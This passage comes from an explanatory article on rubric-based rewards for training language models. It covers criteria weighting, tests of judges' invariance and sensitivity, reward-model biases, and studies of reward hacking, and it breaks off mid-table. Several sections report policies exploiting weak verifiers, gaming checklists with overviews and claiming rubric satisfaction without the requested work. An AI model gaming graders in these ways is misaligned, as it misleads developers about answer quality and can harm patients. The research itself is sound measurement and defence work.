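*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the scores is the weak point, because meeting some criteria can compensate for missing others. Suppose the medical assistant's rubric gives "states the correct dose" a weight of 5 and five easy criteria a weight of 1 each. Two of the easy criteria concern dosing: saying how long to wait between doses, and warning that cold remedies may contain the same drug. The other three are recommending rest, heat and a follow-up visit. An answer that gives only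 the correct dose scores 5 out of 10, the same as an answer that meets every criterion except the dose.

Suppose the assistant gets the dose right 40% of the time and meets each easy criterion 50% of the time. Learning to meet the easy ones every time would raise its expected reward by 0.25. Getting the dose right 90% of the time would raise it by the same amount. But that requires medical knowledge, while meeting the easy criteria takes five stock sentences. A heavier weight for the dose would help, but in a rubric with thirty criteria it would have to outweigh the other twenty-nine combined.

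Alternatively, the developer can stop treating the criteria as interchangeable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some criteria as essential and sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups the criteria and awards each group's combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. The table applies both methods to the example. The two-group version puts the dose criterion and the two easy dosing criteria in one group, with a combined weight of 7, and the other three criteria in another, with a combined weight of 3.

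| Answer | Weighted sum | Dose essential | Two groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose only | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything except the dose | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Dose and both other dosing facts | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Making the dose essential puts the answers in the right order. Using the two groups gives a worse ranking than the plain sum, because the answer with only the dose now ranks below the one without it. A developer should therefore group criteria only if meeting some of them is worthless without meeting the rest.

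Joint requirements also weaken the learning signal when the assistant rarely meets the other criteria. With two groups, and assuming the criteria are met independently, each percentage point of improvement on the dose adds 0.7 points of expected reward times the probability that the answer meets both other dosing criteria. If the assistant meets each of those 90% of the time, the gain is 0.57 points, slightly more than the 0.5 under the plain sum. If it meets each only 30% of the time, the gain is 0.06, so early in training the assistant gets almost no reward for learning the dose.

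With all six criteria in one group, most answers score zero. A common training algorithm samples several answers to the same question and learns only from the differences in their rewards. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of meeting each criterion. It then meets all six about 5% of the time. If the algorithm samples eight answers, they will all get the same reward 68% of the time, and the assistant will learn nothing from them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that using one group gave identical rewards to about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers.

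The definition of clinical usefulness has a rule against dangerous errors, but it still lets strength in some qualities offset weakness in others. An answer with no recommendation but perfect scores on safety, fit and clarity still gets 8 points out of 12. If that answer is no use to the man with back pain, the definition should have made advice essential. A complete definition has to specify which qualities can make up for the absence of others.

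The rubric's weights may also differ from the effective weights in the reward. Some verifiers give graded scores, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap between the scores for a met and an unmet criterion can vary even when the verifier correctly scores the met one higher. Suppose the verifier scores the dose criterion 0.6 when an answer meets it and 0.4 when it doesn't, but scores the advice to rest 0.9 and 0.1. Stating the correct dose then adds 1 point and recommending rest adds 0.8, although their rubric weights are 5 and 1.

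Criteria may also depend on one another, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes the plain sum for ignoring this. For example, explaining why a dose is safe shouldn't earn credit if the dose is wrong.

### Why faults are harder to list

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the verifier to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%.

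Mahmoud and colleagues explain that developers can list the content they want in an answer, but not all the faults it might have. An answer about warfarin and back pain needs to include a handful of facts, but it could contain any number of false, irrelevant or misleading statements. A rubric that lists those facts rewards the policy for adding material and gives it little incentive to leave anything out.

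*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) describes the problem in terms of recall and precision. A rubric measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, but not precision, which the paper defines as the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Suppose one answer meets every criterion in four sentences, and another contains the same four plus sixteen of padding. Both have perfect recall, but the first has 100% precision and the second 20%. The paper's reward is a weighted harmonic mean of recall and precision. With equal weights, the first answer scores 1 and the second 0.33.

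This measure penalizes padding and errors that nobody listed in advance, but it requires judging every sentence. Ryu and colleagues tested five models as judges, and the models' judgments of which sentences were necessary correlated only 0.35 to 0.58 with those of stronger models.

Developers can still list the faults they most expect, such as recommending ibuprofen to the man on warfarin. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, predicts how models will fail before testing any, and 28% of its 1,131 mandatory criteria check that an answer avoids a specific trap. *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels the credit an answer earned on other criteria if it falls into a listed trap.

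The developer could also try to cover every remaining fault with one criterion, such as "contains no dangerous errors". *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which classifies faults in medical rubrics, would call this criterion ungrounded unless it came with reference facts or a procedure for checking. To apply it, the verifier has to make the kind of broad judgment that a rubric is supposed to replace. Ryu and colleagues found that adding two general criteria, for necessity and factual correctness, helped little.

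### Choosing a design

If people understand the quality being rewarded well and it is the same for every prompt, a small specialized model may be enough. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) tested a 2022 translation-judging model with only 550 million parameters on pairs of translations that were hard to tell apart. It chose the better Chinese translation of English text 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. Developers therefore need to test a specialized model on the exact task.

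A rubric suits qualities that experts can describe but that vary by question, such as which drug interactions an answer must mention. Attribute scores make more sense when the same few qualities matter for every question and only their importance changes. Comparisons may be the only practical choice for humor or tone, where people recognize a better answer but can't explain what makes it better.

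Comparisons are expensive to collect, but the reward model trained on them is cheap to run. Rubrics need criteria for every prompt and a verifier throughout training. Ryu and colleagues' medical runs used 12,519 prompts, with 16 answers to each and three passes through the data, so there were about 600,000 answers to grade. A cheaper verifier can also make more errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its decisions, compared with 4.8% for the much more expensive GPT-OSS-120B.

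For the medical assistant, a rubric should cover doses, interactions and urgent symptoms, and dangerous advice should cancel all credit. The developer should also keep an overall preference score, because a judge who reads the whole answer can object to faults the rubric omits. Ryu and colleagues' results support keeping both. Training on a language model's overall preferences produced answers that beat the untrained model's 65% of the time, compared with 3% for training on the standard rubric score. But the preference-trained model's answers covered 28% of the rubric's content, while the rubric-trained model's covered 36%.

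Averaging the two scores would again let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. An answer with 100% on the rubric and 20% overall would tie with one that got 60% on both. The developer could instead require a minimum overall score before any rubric points count, or leave the overall score out of training and use it as a check. I expect the overall score to stay informative for longer if it is left out, because the policy isn't trained to raise it. If the rubric score rises while the overall score falls, the rubric may be missing a fault, or the overall judge may be marking answers down only for their new style. Someone has to read the answers to find out which.

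## Testing the reward as a measuring instrument before training

A developer can test a finished reward by editing answers and checking how the score changes. Turning a medical answer's sentences into a list without changing the advice should leave the score the same. The score should fall if the answer to the man on warfarin is changed to recommend ibuprofen instead of acetaminophen.

### Invariance and sensitivity

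Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a measure for each of these conditions. They study judges, meaning language models that grade text, but the definitions also work for reward models and for rubrics. An edit is construct-preserving if the correct verdict stays the same and construct-changing if it doesn't. Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and let $T(x)$ be the edited text. Then invariance $S$ and sensitivity $R$ are

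$$S = \Pr\big[J(x) = J(T(x))\big] \ \text{ over construct-preserving edits},$$
$$R = \Pr\big[J(x) \neq J(T(x))\big] \ \text{ over construct-changing edits}.$$

A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, because its verdict never changes. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite scores. Averaging $S$ and $R$ would give both useless judges 0.5, so developers need to report the two numbers separately.

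Reliability statistics have the same weakness as invariance. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave language models a questionnaire about their own behavior, such as how often they refuse requests. The questionnaire passed the usual internal consistency checks, but its scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' actual behavior.

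*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) had already measured both properties in judges, although Chen and colleagues believed nobody had. It tested judges on 1,884 answers with added errors and 516 with harmless changes. When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers one at a time, giving it a grading rubric raised the share of harmless changes that didn't affect the score from 71% to 96%, but also raised the share of factual errors that didn't affect the score from 54% to 73%. A developer who measured only invariance would have thought the rubric made the judge better.

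A judge can often gain invariance by losing sensitivity, or the reverse. For example, if only a large difference in score counts as a new verdict, invariance rises and sensitivity falls. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a graded score, turned the scores into verdicts with a cut-off they controlled, and compared the judges' sensitivity at settings where invariance was at least 0.90.

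### What seven judges missed

The study tested whether seven judges, across four domains, detected when a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. A language model edited the sentences used in the test. Three annotators saw both versions of each sentence without knowing which was the original, and marked which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. Any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. An edit was included only if the majority's answer matched its intended effect.

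An earlier version of the procedure used a language model to check whether each edit strengthened a claim. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more certain, each time detecting the change in wording but classifying it as unimportant. Filtering edits this way would limit the test to changes that models already recognize as strengthening a claim.

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the construct-preserving edits and changed it after only 31.9% of the construct-changing ones ($S = 0.945$, $R = 0.319$). The second rate ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the seven judges are small, inexpensive models, so the best current judges may do better. The four domains also test a single construct, overclaiming, and judges might be more sensitive to other errors, such as a wrong dose.

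The 94.5% invariance figure is probably too high, because it covers edits to formatting, word order and formality but not length, which is one of the most common routes to reward hacking. Chen and colleagues planned five kinds of harmless edit, but dropped the two that lengthened sentences because the annotators couldn't agree that they were harmless. At first, the model that wrote the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. After the researchers fixed this, one annotator still thought that describing something more precisely changed what the sentence claimed.

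### Scope and strength

A claim can go beyond its evidence in scope or in strength. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "In older adults, this exercise may relieve back pain." Changing "older adults" to "adults" overstates the scope, because the sentence now covers more people. Changing "may relieve" to "relieves" overstates the strength, because the sentence now states the effect with more certainty for the same people.

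The judges noticed 38.3% of the edits to scope and 26.2% of the edits to strength. All seven judges noticed edits to scope more often, though for one of them the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. They were best at noticing a stronger quantifier, such as "all" in place of "some" (44.5%), and worst at noticing a missing hedge such as "may" (21.0%). But they noticed a deleted condition, which counts as a change in strength, more often than a wider population, which counts as a change in scope. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different grouping of the edits fits the results about as well. They also state in their abstract that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they didn't run that experiment.

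If a reward doesn't penalize missing hedges, a medical assistant can turn "usually safe" into "safe" without losing reward. Human raters may not correct this, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported the fewest errors in the answers that sounded most authoritative.

### Features that reward models like more than people do

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model asked to add jargon to an answer may also change the tone or fix a clumsy sentence. So they had the model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Because the model had rewritten both texts, most of its other changes should cancel out.

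For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time. Choosing at random would produce disagreement on about half of the pairs with a clear favorite. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. For lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. The language model judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about 50%.

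Some of these preferences may have started as slight patterns in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any. The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices, but −0.12 with people's choices on the same edited pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on counterfactual pairs. To make these, they took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and added the feature to the rejected answer. Overall, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Because the feature appears only in the worse answer of each new pair, the reward model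 learns to treat it as a fault when it may be irrelevant. The models had already scored lists about as favorably as people did, so the extra penalty overcorrected.

Training on ties avoids this problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* pairs two answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to give each a 50% chance of being preferred. For example, two answers about warfarin should get equal scores as replies to a question about taxes, however long or well formatted they are. The method also uses pairs that differ in a single quality, so the model learns to respond to that quality as well as to ignore irrelevant features. It improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

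### Test sets that surface form can solve

RewardBench consists of pairs of responses with a label for the better one, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. This looks like a direct test of validity, but a model can get many pairs right without understanding them. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that saw only surface form, such as length, punctuation and fragments of words. They audited five public test sets. One of them, HelpSteer2, rates responses individually, so it has no comparable accuracy figure. On the other four, where guessing would be right half the time, the results were:

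| Test set | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

RewardBench tried to prevent length from giving away the answer by keeping preferred responses no longer than rejected ones. The preferred response was still longer in 40.3% of pairs, but choosing the shorter response was correct in the other 59.7%. Length therefore remained a clue, now favoring the shorter response, so a reward model that simply scores short answers higher does better than chance. Such a model might also give higher scores to medical answers that leave out warnings.

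Good reward models such as ArmoRM score far above the surface predictors on RewardBench, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that high agreement with labels is not evidence of validity. A gain of one or two points over those predictors is harder to interpret, because it could come entirely from using length better. Developers should therefore report the best surface predictor's accuracy next to the reward model's.

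RM-Bench did best because it includes every response in three styles and compares all the combinations, which makes style a poor guide to the right answer. MT-Bench's labels are people's votes, so its result could mean that people prefer certain surface features.

### A worked test for the medical assistant

The developer starts with 50 answers to patients who take warfarin and makes eight edits to each, one at a time. Four of the edits should leave clinical usefulness unchanged and four should reduce it.

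The written definition makes it possible to decide which group each edit belongs in. A sympathetic opening belongs with the harmless edits because the definition gives no credit for warmth. If the definition included comfort, adding one should raise the score. Replacing "blood-clotting test" with "INR" makes an answer worse for a patient but not for a pharmacist.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 kinds of medical error that the developer can use as ideas for harmful edits, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and unjustified confidence. The researchers inserted these errors one at a time into otherwise unchanged answers. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. Rubric scores often stayed the same, in one case after a hundredfold error in a dose. The rubrics worked best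 when a criterion named the exact fact that was wrong. The developer should therefore choose the edits without looking at the rubric, or the test will cover only what the rubric already checks.

One of the harmless edits quotes a myth to reject it: "Some websites recommend ibuprofen, but you should avoid it." A grader may penalize the false recommendation even though the answer rejects it. This problem led Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, to withdraw a claim that errors spread between AI agents. The judge may have counted an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as the agent's own mistake. In a later version of the experiment, the hallucination rate appeared to rise by 0.265 when agents shared messages. The difference was close to zero once other language model judges separated reports from assertions, although no person has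 checked their labels.

Pharmacists who don't know which version is the original should confirm what each edit does. A reward model almost never gives two versions exactly the same score, so the developer also needs a tolerance. Here a score counts as unchanged if it moves by less than 0.41, the gap at which the reward model predicts that 60% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The counts below are invented.

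| Edit | Correct result | Fell | Rose | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn sentences into a list | Unchanged | 1 | 3 | 46 |
| Reorder sentences | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| Add a sympathetic opening | Unchanged | 1 | 14 | 35 |
| Quote a myth and reject it | Unchanged | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| Recommend ibuprofen, not acetaminophen | Fall | 41 | 1 | 8 |
| Delete the signs of bleeding | Fall | 12 | 6 | 32 |
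| Change "usually safe" to "completely safe" | Fall | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Change "blood-clotting test" to "INR" | Fall | 16 | 5 | 29 |

The score stayed the same for 176 of the 200 harmless edits and moved for 96 of the 200 harmful ones, so

$$S = \frac{46+48+35+47}{200} = 0.88, \qquad R = \frac{42+18+15+21}{200} = 0.48.$$

This $R$ is too high because it counts any change in score as a success, including the 21 of 96 cases where the score rose after the answer got worse. Counting only the falls gives 75 out of 200, or 0.375. Subtracting the 21 rises from the 75 falls before dividing by 200 gives 0.27, which also removes changes that are equally likely to go in either direction.

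*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how much this kind of subtraction can matter. Six LLM judges looked for errors in the work of AI agents that used hospital records. Some errors, such as skipping a required lab test, didn't change the agent's final answer. Judges given only that answer flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty, and flagged runs with these errors no more often. Their raw detection rate would have suggested that they caught about half of these errors, although they couldn't detect them at all. When the judges were also given the agent's actions and the records, the difference between the two rates rose to about 0.8. Similarly, a reward based only on the medical assistant's answer can't measure whether the assistant looked up the man's other medicines.

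The individual rows are more useful than the totals. If the developer hadn't thought to test sympathetic openings, $S$ would have been 0.94 for the same reward. The rows also show that a policy could raise its score by opening with sympathy or by calling a drug completely safe.

The reward failed to penalize ibuprofen in 9 of 50 cases, so dangerous errors need a stricter standard than an average. Even if the reward had penalized it in all 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The developer should therefore test many more pairs of this kind.

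### What passing can and cannot show

Training uses the score itself, so it can still favor a feature that passes the invariance test. Suppose a sympathetic opening adds 0.3 to the score, which is within the tolerance. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds in favor of the sympathetic version by $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20. The effects of several such features can also add up in one answer. The developer should therefore report the average change in score for each harmless edit, along with how often the change exceeds the tolerance.

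The test answers also predate training, and the trained policy will produce different ones. This fixed set of responses on which a developer tests a reward is called the audit distribution. A later section covers a proof that passing a fixed test set can't certify a corrected reward. The developer can make the test somewhat harder by applying the edits to answers chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling. This is closer to what training does, but it still only finds answers that the untrained policy can produce.

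*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar limit for accuracy on a test set. Accuracy was a good guide to how well a reward model would choose among finished responses. The paper calls high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, because the result also depends on the training setup. It recommends that developers use the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to train their own within their setup.

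High invariance and sensitivity would show that the reward follows the definition on the edits tested, but not that the definition is right. A failure is easier to act on. If calling a drug "completely safe" raises the score, the developer knows what to fix. The untrained model probably writes that phrase often enough for training to reinforce it.

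## Whether written criteria reduce reward hacking

Editing fixed answers can reveal flaws in a reward, but only training shows whether a model exploits them. To test whether written criteria reduce reward hacking, researchers need to train one model on a reward that uses criteria and another on a reward that doesn't, then compare their answers. Researchers have done part of this in several experiments, and have mostly found that criteria raise benchmark scores. There is much less evidence that criteria reduce hacking. In medicine, training on criteria has made answers worse in ways the criteria didn't cover.

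Developers trained models on written rules before they used rubrics. In 2022, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow partly on raters' judgments of whether its replies broke specific rules. In 2024, OpenAI described rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks short statements about a reply, such as whether a refusal includes an apology. Those rules covered broad types of conversation, but in more recent work, researchers write separate criteria for each prompt.

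### Training with criteria and without them

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Another language model wrote criteria for each question. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward by rating each answer from 1 to 10, either with or without the criteria. Using the criteria improved the trained model's score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores worked less well overall.

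Some of this gain could have come from reference answers, which the criteria-writing model had read. A smaller experiment separates the two effects. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, with these scores:

| Basis of the reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by criteria | 32.0% | 35.9% |

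Criteria added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. The gain didn't depend on having a more capable model write the criteria. In a similar run, GPT-4o-mini wrote them itself without a reference answer, and the score was 32.7%. The same model gave a more useful reward when it worked from criteria written beforehand, which is good evidence that deciding what counts before judging improves the judgments.

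The HealthBench gain isn't evidence of less reward hacking, because Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare the reward with an independent measure as training went on. GPT-4o-mini graded the models both during training and on HealthBench, so a mistake that raised the reward could also raise the final score. HealthBench also awards points for meeting criteria, as the reward did. The multiple-choice test avoids both problems, and the gain there was much smaller.

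Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with conventional reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 user instructions and had a large language model write a checklist for each one. The same model scored pairs of responses on every item, sometimes with help from a short program. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring response. One baseline used the same scoring model with nearly the same prompt but no checklist. Another used Skywork, a leading reward model.

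| Training | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | **55.1** | **44.8** |
| Judge with a checklist | **84.1** | **75.3** | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response meets explicit requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole responses. Using a checklist beat using the same judge without one on all four benchmarks and on a fifth. But the reward model did better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and, by a wide margin, on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too strong.

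One of their examples suggests how a checklist helps. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments in several languages. When it had to decide whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct translation 95 and the fragments 0.

Which reward does better depends on the test, though, as it did in Ryu and colleagues' medical runs. A reward tends to produce models that do well on tests resembling it. A developer can't tell from such a test whether the model has lost something that neither the reward nor the test measures.

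In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes gamed the checklists by writing an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, leave out excessive or irrelevant material, and suit the context. Their successful reward therefore combined specific criteria with a broad judgment about the whole response.

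### Criteria and over-optimization

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, tracked what happened as training continued. They argue that a reward mainly needs to rank the best answers correctly. In their model, the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy reward rearranges those answers. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of an answer with proxy score $u$. Optimal training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ then produces answers whose average quality is a weighted average of $q$:

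$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}.$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. Misranking bad answers therefore does little harm.

This model leaves out the most familiar kind of reward hacking because it treats the proxy score as a function of true quality alone. Two equally good answers always get the same score, however long or confident they are. The model also limits the damage from errors in ranking the best answers. If the proxy ranks the best tenth of answers in reverse order, training can at worst produce answers at the 90th percentile of the original ones. For training to make answers worse than they were before, the proxy would have to misrank answers over a much larger range of quality.

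In the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric from each prompt alone, then refined it by comparing strong answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. For one medical prompt about serious symptoms, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging. A model trained on the initial medical rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model, while one trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs of strong answers won 34.4%. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, in these comparisons and on HealthBench. Models trained on the refined rubrics declined much later.

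This is direct evidence that better criteria can delay over-optimization. But the comparison doesn't show whether having criteria is better than having none, because all the rewards in it were rubrics. GPT-4.1 also chose the winners, so a better rubric here means one that captures more of GPT-4.1's preferences.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much the reward specified. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, and a larger model judged which responses exploited the reward. When the reward checked only the form of the response, in a way that favored refusals, the smallest model exploited it in 42.6% of cases. Adding a check against keywords from a reference answer cut the rate to 25.5%. Adding a second keyword check, for visual evidence, raised the rate slightly to 27.7%, and from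 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous cases. An extra criterion can make a reward easier to exploit if the check for it is poor. However, the worst reward was deliberately crude, so the comparison doesn't show how criteria compare with a competent overall judgment.

In three of these studies, criteria worked better when they were written or revised with answers in view. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the model writing the criteria could read a reference answer. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model read responses of varying quality and list the ways they could fail, which raised the FollowBench score to 75.3, compared with 72.8 for checklists written from the instruction alone. Zhang and colleagues improved their rubrics by comparing strong answers. These results support Shankar and colleagues' view that people discover criteria by grading, and they support testing a definition on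 pilot answers before freezing it. However, language models wrote most of the criteria in these experiments, and experts may foresee more than the models did.

### How training exploits a verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, did the most detailed study of reward hacking with rubrics. They separate two causes. The verifier may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric rewards the wrong things.

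In both medicine and science, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The four runs otherwise used the same training settings. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers on the same rubrics but never supplied a training reward. Any disagreement between the verifier and the panel therefore came from how they applied the rubric.

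Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at which criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

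In medicine with the weak verifier, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to small policies.

The exploitation rate can rise even when a policy isn't learning to fool the verifier. Suppose there are 1,000 criteria that the answers never meet, and at each check the verifier wrongly credits a random 10% of them. About 90 of these 100 credits will be new since the previous check. If the policy also learns to meet 140 other criteria between two checks early in training, the exploitation rate is 90 out of 230 new credits, or 39%. Later, when it learns to meet only 48, the rate is 90 out of 138, or 65%. The verifier makes the same number of mistakes at each check, and the rate rises only because real learning slows down.

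However, random mistakes can't explain the rest of the results. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's reward had leveled off, whereas a constant rate of random error would have left the difference between them roughly unchanged. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids the problem with newly credited criteria by reporting the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects.

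The difference between the verifiers looked modest before training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's grades with those of medical experts on a separate set of GPT-4 answers, using a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B 80, and the panel members 80 to 81. Yet over the course of training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many credits that the panel rejected as GPT-OSS-120B did. A small difference on fixed answers can become a large one once a policy trains against the verifier. The panel is also far from infallible, and GPT-OSS-120B agrees with experts about as well as the panel does.

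### Three kinds of verifier error

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require an answer to name two signs of bleeding and recommend urgent care, and the verifier might give credit for the signs alone. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied. An answer that recommends acetaminophen may imply that the patient should avoid ibuprofen, but a patient could easily miss that. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim, as when it discusses blood thinners without mentioning that ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding.

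The proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers, in both fields and throughout training. Clearer criteria could prevent some of these errors. A developer could split a criterion that has two requirements, or specify that the answer must state the warning explicitly. But splitting criteria gives the policy more chances to earn partial credit for an answer that is useless without the missing part.

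Policies can also influence the verifier more directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric while omitting the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The judge sometimes gave such answers high scores. Late in training, all eight sampled answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score could not distinguish between answers in those groups.

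### The HealthBench check and an early warning

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They describe this drop as a quarter of the gain, but these figures give about 20%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Hacking therefore canceled only part of the weak-verifier model's improvement on this test.

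Running three expensive judges throughout training isn't always practical. The researchers therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, they put the rubric $C$ in the prompt and had the policy write answers. They then calculated how probable the policy would find those same answers with and without the rubric. If $T$ is the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) in an answer $y$, the gap is the average of

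$$\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x, C)\Big].$$

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it. The gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy answers ordinary questions more like it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

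But the gap can't reveal anything missing from the rubric, because it compares the policy with its own attempts to satisfy the rubric. The untrained medical model did much better on such attempts, scoring 0.75 from the panel with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Many criteria state the fact an answer should contain, so the rubric gives the model much of the answer.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

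Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether accurate verification was enough. They took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also scored five qualities and gave an overall score, each from 1 to 7:

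| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
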